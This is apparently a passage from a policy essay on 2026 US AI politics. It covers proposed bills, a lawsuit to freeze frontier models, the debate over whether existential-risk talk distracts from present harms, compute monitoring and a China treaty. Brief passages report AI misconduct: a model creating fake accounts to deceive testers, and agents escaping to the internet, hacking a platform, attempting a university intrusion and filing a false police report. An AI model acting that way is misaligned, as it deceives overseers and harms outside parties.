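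In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India. They compared plants that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as the law then allowed, with plants to which the researchers randomly assigned auditors. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors chosen by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and their plants then polluted less. There are far fewer AI companies, and their tests are harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but a law could copy the central fund and random assignment.

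The SAFE AI Act removes the company's influence by using government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) preferred "truly independent monitors," and his MONITOR Act relies on outside organizations. But a government that licenses verifiers can threaten the license of one whose findings it dislikes.

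None of the three bills puts the regulator outside the president's control. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, and the president can fire its secretary at any time. A commission with members from both parties would be more independent in theory. Congress designed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that way, but Trump fired one of its members in June 2025. Requiring evaluators to send their full findings to Congress and state attorneys general, as well as to the Commerce Department, may be a more durable protection because no single official could suppress them.

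## Where the three campaigns work together and where they conflict

The alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws only had to agree to oppose it. In 2026 some of its members tried to agree on goals, mostly at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. Populists and safety advocates have since signed the same declaration and spoken at the same conference, and a few have backed the same bill. Local opponents have taken little part.

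### A declaration and a conference

The Pro-Human AI Declaration dates from a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), its backers included Steve Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 30 principles, with something for each kind of backer. Safety advocates get the institute's proposed ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions for lifting it, and a required off-switch for powerful systems. Populists get opposition to AI monopolies and government bailouts. Parents and churches get limits on chatbots that form emotional attachments with children.

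The declaration offers less to local opponents, and it does not mention police, cameras or data centers. One of its principles would let people see, correct and delete their personal data, which could allow a driver to erase a license plate camera's record of her movements. But the signers agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, so the declaration does not commit them to supporting that right.

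The institute also surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February, asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements. It reported that more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI and accountability for companies. Few people will choose a statement against accountability, and the answers do not show which laws respondents would accept or what they would give up for them.

The Future of Life Institute had worked with populists before. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed its October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, along with the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, according to the institute. Five months later he banned license plate readers from state highways, but he has treated the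 two issues separately.

On September 15, 2026, the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who favor strong rules. Bannon followed him and attacked the same companies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that the speakers largely agreed that stronger safeguards were needed but not on what those should be.

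### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act eight days after the assembly. Its supporters combine populist language with the safety advocates' fears. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office blames "AI oligarchs" for building machines that humans cannot control. Casar had urged Democrats earlier in the year to become "AI populists", according to Dahlkamp and Brugger's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (2026).

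The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

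Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Most people would call a system that only matches humans artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence, so the ban would apply earlier than its name suggests. It would also cover systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Claude Mythos 5 has already shown that ability by creating fake accounts during the British test. Read literally, the bill could prohibit some models already in use, although Casar said it would not pause all AI.

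Some people who work in the laboratories supported the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. But Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Steinhauser wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

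The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and was still asking his colleagues to pass a ban. His bill was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues then considered serious. He and the sponsors of those three will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that, in the same speech, Sanders called the November votes against data centers "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes clearly showed opposition to data centers, but most of the evidence suggests that those voters cared more about their electricity bills than about superintelligence. Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That poll supports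 Sanders better, though people who see a risk may not support his bill.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. One plaintiff was the Alliance for Secure AI, which in September had declined to endorse Sanders's permanent ban. The others were Public Citizen, a consumer group, Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. A court order could be narrower or more temporary than the ban, which may explain why the alliance supported the lawsuit but not the ban.

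The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that breaks another law, even if private groups could not sue under that other law. They first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies. They say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, that such costs can be enough.

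The harder step is showing that building a model is unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint challenges five practices, including self-improving AI and the development of artificial general intelligence. No law specifically forbids either, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

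The strongest evidence is of interference with property, because it has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents that reached the internet in July and hacked another company's platform. It also lists an attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. A judge could order the companies to prevent such incidents without agreeing that all new development must stop.

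The plaintiffs quote the companies' executives as evidence of future harm. Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But an executive can believe a technology is dangerous and still think his company reduces the risk by building it carefully, which is roughly Anthropic's position. No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and no court had ruled.

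### The quarrel over the 2023 pause letter

Safety advocates and researchers who study the social harms of AI have argued for years about which dangers deserve attention. The argument became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had warned about bias in large language models and the environmental harm they cause.

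Those four researchers rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as labeling AI-generated media, but thought its talk of powerful digital minds advertised the products it warned about. In their view, it also drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, using people's data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules for those practices and said the companies, not the machines, were responsible.

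*Nature* made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. The philosopher Huw Price responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen had already argued, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), that present harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. Software that spreads false information, for example, could make it harder for a society to respond to a pandemic or a war.

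When Sanders proposed his ban, some people still dismissed the fear of apocalypse as another way to promote the industry, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Safety advocates can reply that companies do not usually promote a product by telling investors it might kill everyone. But a sincere warning can still make a product sound impressive, so guessing at motives cannot settle the argument. The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms is easier to test.

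### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate problems, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different dangers.

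The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made participants in the United States and Britain more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher throughout. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about present harms.

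The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small distraction effect. If we assume for simplicity that a third of the participants read each kind of headline and that about half of each group were worried about present harms, a difference of roughly 2.3 percentage points between two groups would have been unlikely to arise by chance.

Hoes does not seem to have favored the side her results helped, since she called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes from the safety advocates' side, objected to the phrase but pointed out that any bias she had would have worked against her finding.

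The experiments measured what individuals worried about after reading a few headlines. Gebru and her colleagues were also concerned about what companies, lawmakers and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open how distraction affects regulators' attention, funding and expertise. For example, a legislature might have time for only one bill even if people care equally about both dangers.

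The evidence on legislatures is less rigorous, but it supports the same conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found its claims largely unsupported. One of its examples is Gavin Newsom, who signed more than a dozen AI bills on present problems, such as faked images and election advertising, in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill about future risks. Most of the AI measures that states adopted in 2025 also dealt with present problems rather than catastrophic risk.

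The Institute for Justice recorded about as many license plate camera cancellations in September 2026 as in August, even though Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month brought a surge of attention to the risk of extinction. This is another rough check on whether that attention distracted towns from surveillance. It covers only one month, and the state orders in Texas and Florida would have kept the number up anyway.

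The critics' concern about funding is harder to judge and remains unresolved. A foundation that pays for research on superintelligence may have less money for work on housing algorithms, or it may never have wanted to fund that work.

### Removing a system or controlling its development

A resident who wants a camera taken down knows the campaign has succeeded when the camera is gone. Safety advocates would rather stop a dangerous frontier model before anyone builds it, because they fear that removal would come too late. Someone may already have copied the model, or it may have done its damage while only the company's own staff could use it.

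Local opponents can reply that such controls would not help them. Software that reads license plates needs far less computation than the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 calculations, and licensing the largest models would not limit who can search a driver's movements. Safety advocates can answer that removing every camera in the country would not stop a laboratory from training a model that its staff cannot control.

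Both campaigns can press their demands at the same time, so their disagreement matters mainly when politicians offer to satisfy only one campaign. The federal law that Trump called for in December 2025 would have been such an offer, because it would have preserved most of the local opponents' gains but not California's AI safety law. An alliance could prevent such a deal only if local opponents rejected a law that left most of their gains intact.

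Both approaches also require officials to find out whether any copies remain after a system or its data is destroyed. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a federal department oversee the destruction of a superintelligence, and San Diego worked with Flock to erase the city's license plate data after voting to end the program. A company that holds the model or the data knows more about its copies than an outsider does, so officials would need the power to inspect its systems.

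### A strong regulator that few people trust

Safety advocates need somebody with the power to stop a rich company, but populists and local opponents have reasons to fear giving that power to Washington. Many towns turned against their cameras because federal agents had searched the data, and Bannon distrusts the agencies that would have to enforce the rules he wants.

The Pro-Human declaration leaves this unresolved. Its signers want democratic support for major decisions about AI, instead of "unilateral corporate or government decree", but they also want independent overseers with the authority to prohibit a system. The Sanders–Casar bill gives oversight to a cabinet department, whose head the president could fire. A voter who supported the ban while Sanders was arguing for it might change their mind once a president from the other party chose the department's head.

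Safety advocates can reply that a few companies nobody elected already hold central power over AI. A regulator of frontier AI would mostly supervise those companies and would not need files on ordinary citizens, and its decisions could be open to challenge in court. Local opponents have learned from license plate readers that officials find new uses for powers and data they already have, so they would want these limits written into the law.

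Leaving a slowdown to the companies raises antitrust problems. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, and argued that the agreement could harm paying subscribers. Safety advocates may welcome a joint slowdown, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk violating antitrust law. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government. People who distrust both the government and the companies would then have to decide which they distrust less.

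### Monitoring computing power

To enforce a limit on training, a regulator has to know who has enough chips to break it. The usual proposals would make data center owners register large groups of chips, let inspectors count them and require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. A civil liberties group could see a government register of who uses powerful computers, and for what, as another surveillance network that officials might later use for other purposes.

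Supporters reply that the register could be very small. A good gaming graphics card performs roughly 10^14 calculations a second, so it would need about 32,000 years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. Inspectors could ignore everybody except the owners of very large data centers. The regulator would be watching companies that can afford lawyers, whereas a license plate reader records every driver who passes.

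That answer weakens if training becomes more efficient. Suppose again that the calculations needed to reach a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. After *n* years, a card that performs 10^14 calculations a second would need

10^26 / (3^*n* × 10^14) seconds

to produce a model as capable as one at today's threshold. After ten years that is about 1.7 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over six months. The real figure would be higher, because a single card lacks the memory for such a model, and progress could slow. But a regulator that wanted to keep that ability out of private hands would eventually have to monitor small firms and perhaps hobbyists, or else give up.

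Some safety advocates accept this. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested that nobody should be allowed more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. This would slow the decline in the computation a model needs, but it would also limit what scientists may study and publish. People who think superintelligence would kill everyone see these restrictions as a small sacrifice. Others would be accepting a definite loss of privacy and freedom to prevent a danger they think is unlikely.

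As a compromise, a regulator could record only groups of chips above a published size and delete the records of any group that falls below it, much as New Hampshire's police must delete plate reader data unconnected to a crime. The regulator could also bar other agencies from using the register and let an outside auditor check its searches. The size limit would be hard to set, because a limit high enough to protect privacy might be too high to prevent what safety advocates fear.

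### A treaty with China or a quarantine

At the assembly, Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, with no chips or other American technology going to China, before Washington turned to rules at home.

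Sanders and Bannon each have an answer to the objection that a country that slows down alone will lose. Sanders points to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan, a conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Under a similar agreement, the United States and China would both slow down, and inspectors would check that neither cheated. Bannon's plan would hold China back whether or not it agreed, which might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely.

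Bannon could object that China might sign a treaty, cheat and use the pause to catch up. Sanders could reply that a quarantine gives China a strong reason to build its own chips in places American inspectors cannot visit. A quarantine also would not help if an American company lost control of its own system. Some safety advocates want to keep selling China only chips that inspectors can track, but that would not fully satisfy either man.

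Their positions overlap more in the bill than they did on stage. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and lists export controls as one way to prevent its development elsewhere. Controls could put pressure on China to accept a treaty and help enforce one later. The remaining dispute is over when to lift them. A negotiator might offer China chips in return for inspections, but Bannon's quarantine would rule out that trade.

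Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He and Sanders would start the pause immediately and negotiate at the same time. That would set an example, but it would give up some bargaining power if the other side sees that America has already stopped.

### Whether local campaigners take up frontier AI

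There is little sign that the three campaigns work together. The campaigns that DeFlock and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) run against plate readers do not depend on any view about superintelligence. None of the four nonprofits in the California lawsuit is known for fighting cameras or data centers in particular towns.

The main opponents of the cameras also didn't sign a joint appeal to the Senate on September 16, 2026, in which 20 organizations asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and freedom for the states to go further. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause, but not the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the ACLU, the Institute for Justice or DeFlock. The absence of these four groups doesn't prove disagreement, since they may have had other work or never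 been asked. One signer, Demand Progress, has long campaigned against warrantless government surveillance, so the two causes have some supporters in common.

Data center opponents come closer to frontier AI because they oppose the buildings where companies train it, but their demands mostly concern the buildings themselves. None of the measures on the November ballot would have set rules for what the AI inside could do. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers, mainly because of their effects on power prices, water and the climate. A company could satisfy most of those objections by using cleaner electricity and less water while training the same model.

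The strongest attempt to connect the issues came from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, who in March 2026 proposed halting data center construction nationwide until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) begins with experts' warnings of catastrophe. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the sponsors also wanted to protect communities and the environment and make sure that workers benefited. A town that only wanted to keep its water could support the bill, and safety advocates would gain leverage because developers could not build again until Congress passed AI rules.

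That leverage has limits. Companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have or build new ones abroad. Congress might also pass weak rules to end the moratorium, and a town whose own project had been canceled would have little reason to object.

Safety advocates may need local campaigners more than local campaigners need them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rose when campaigns discussed more immediate harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for groups that campaign and communicate on such issues, so they have an interest in new messages, but the small size of the safety protests supports their finding. Residents who object to a camera or a data center can point to a harm nearby and complain to a council before a scheduled vote, but they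 have no comparable meeting to attend about frontier AI.
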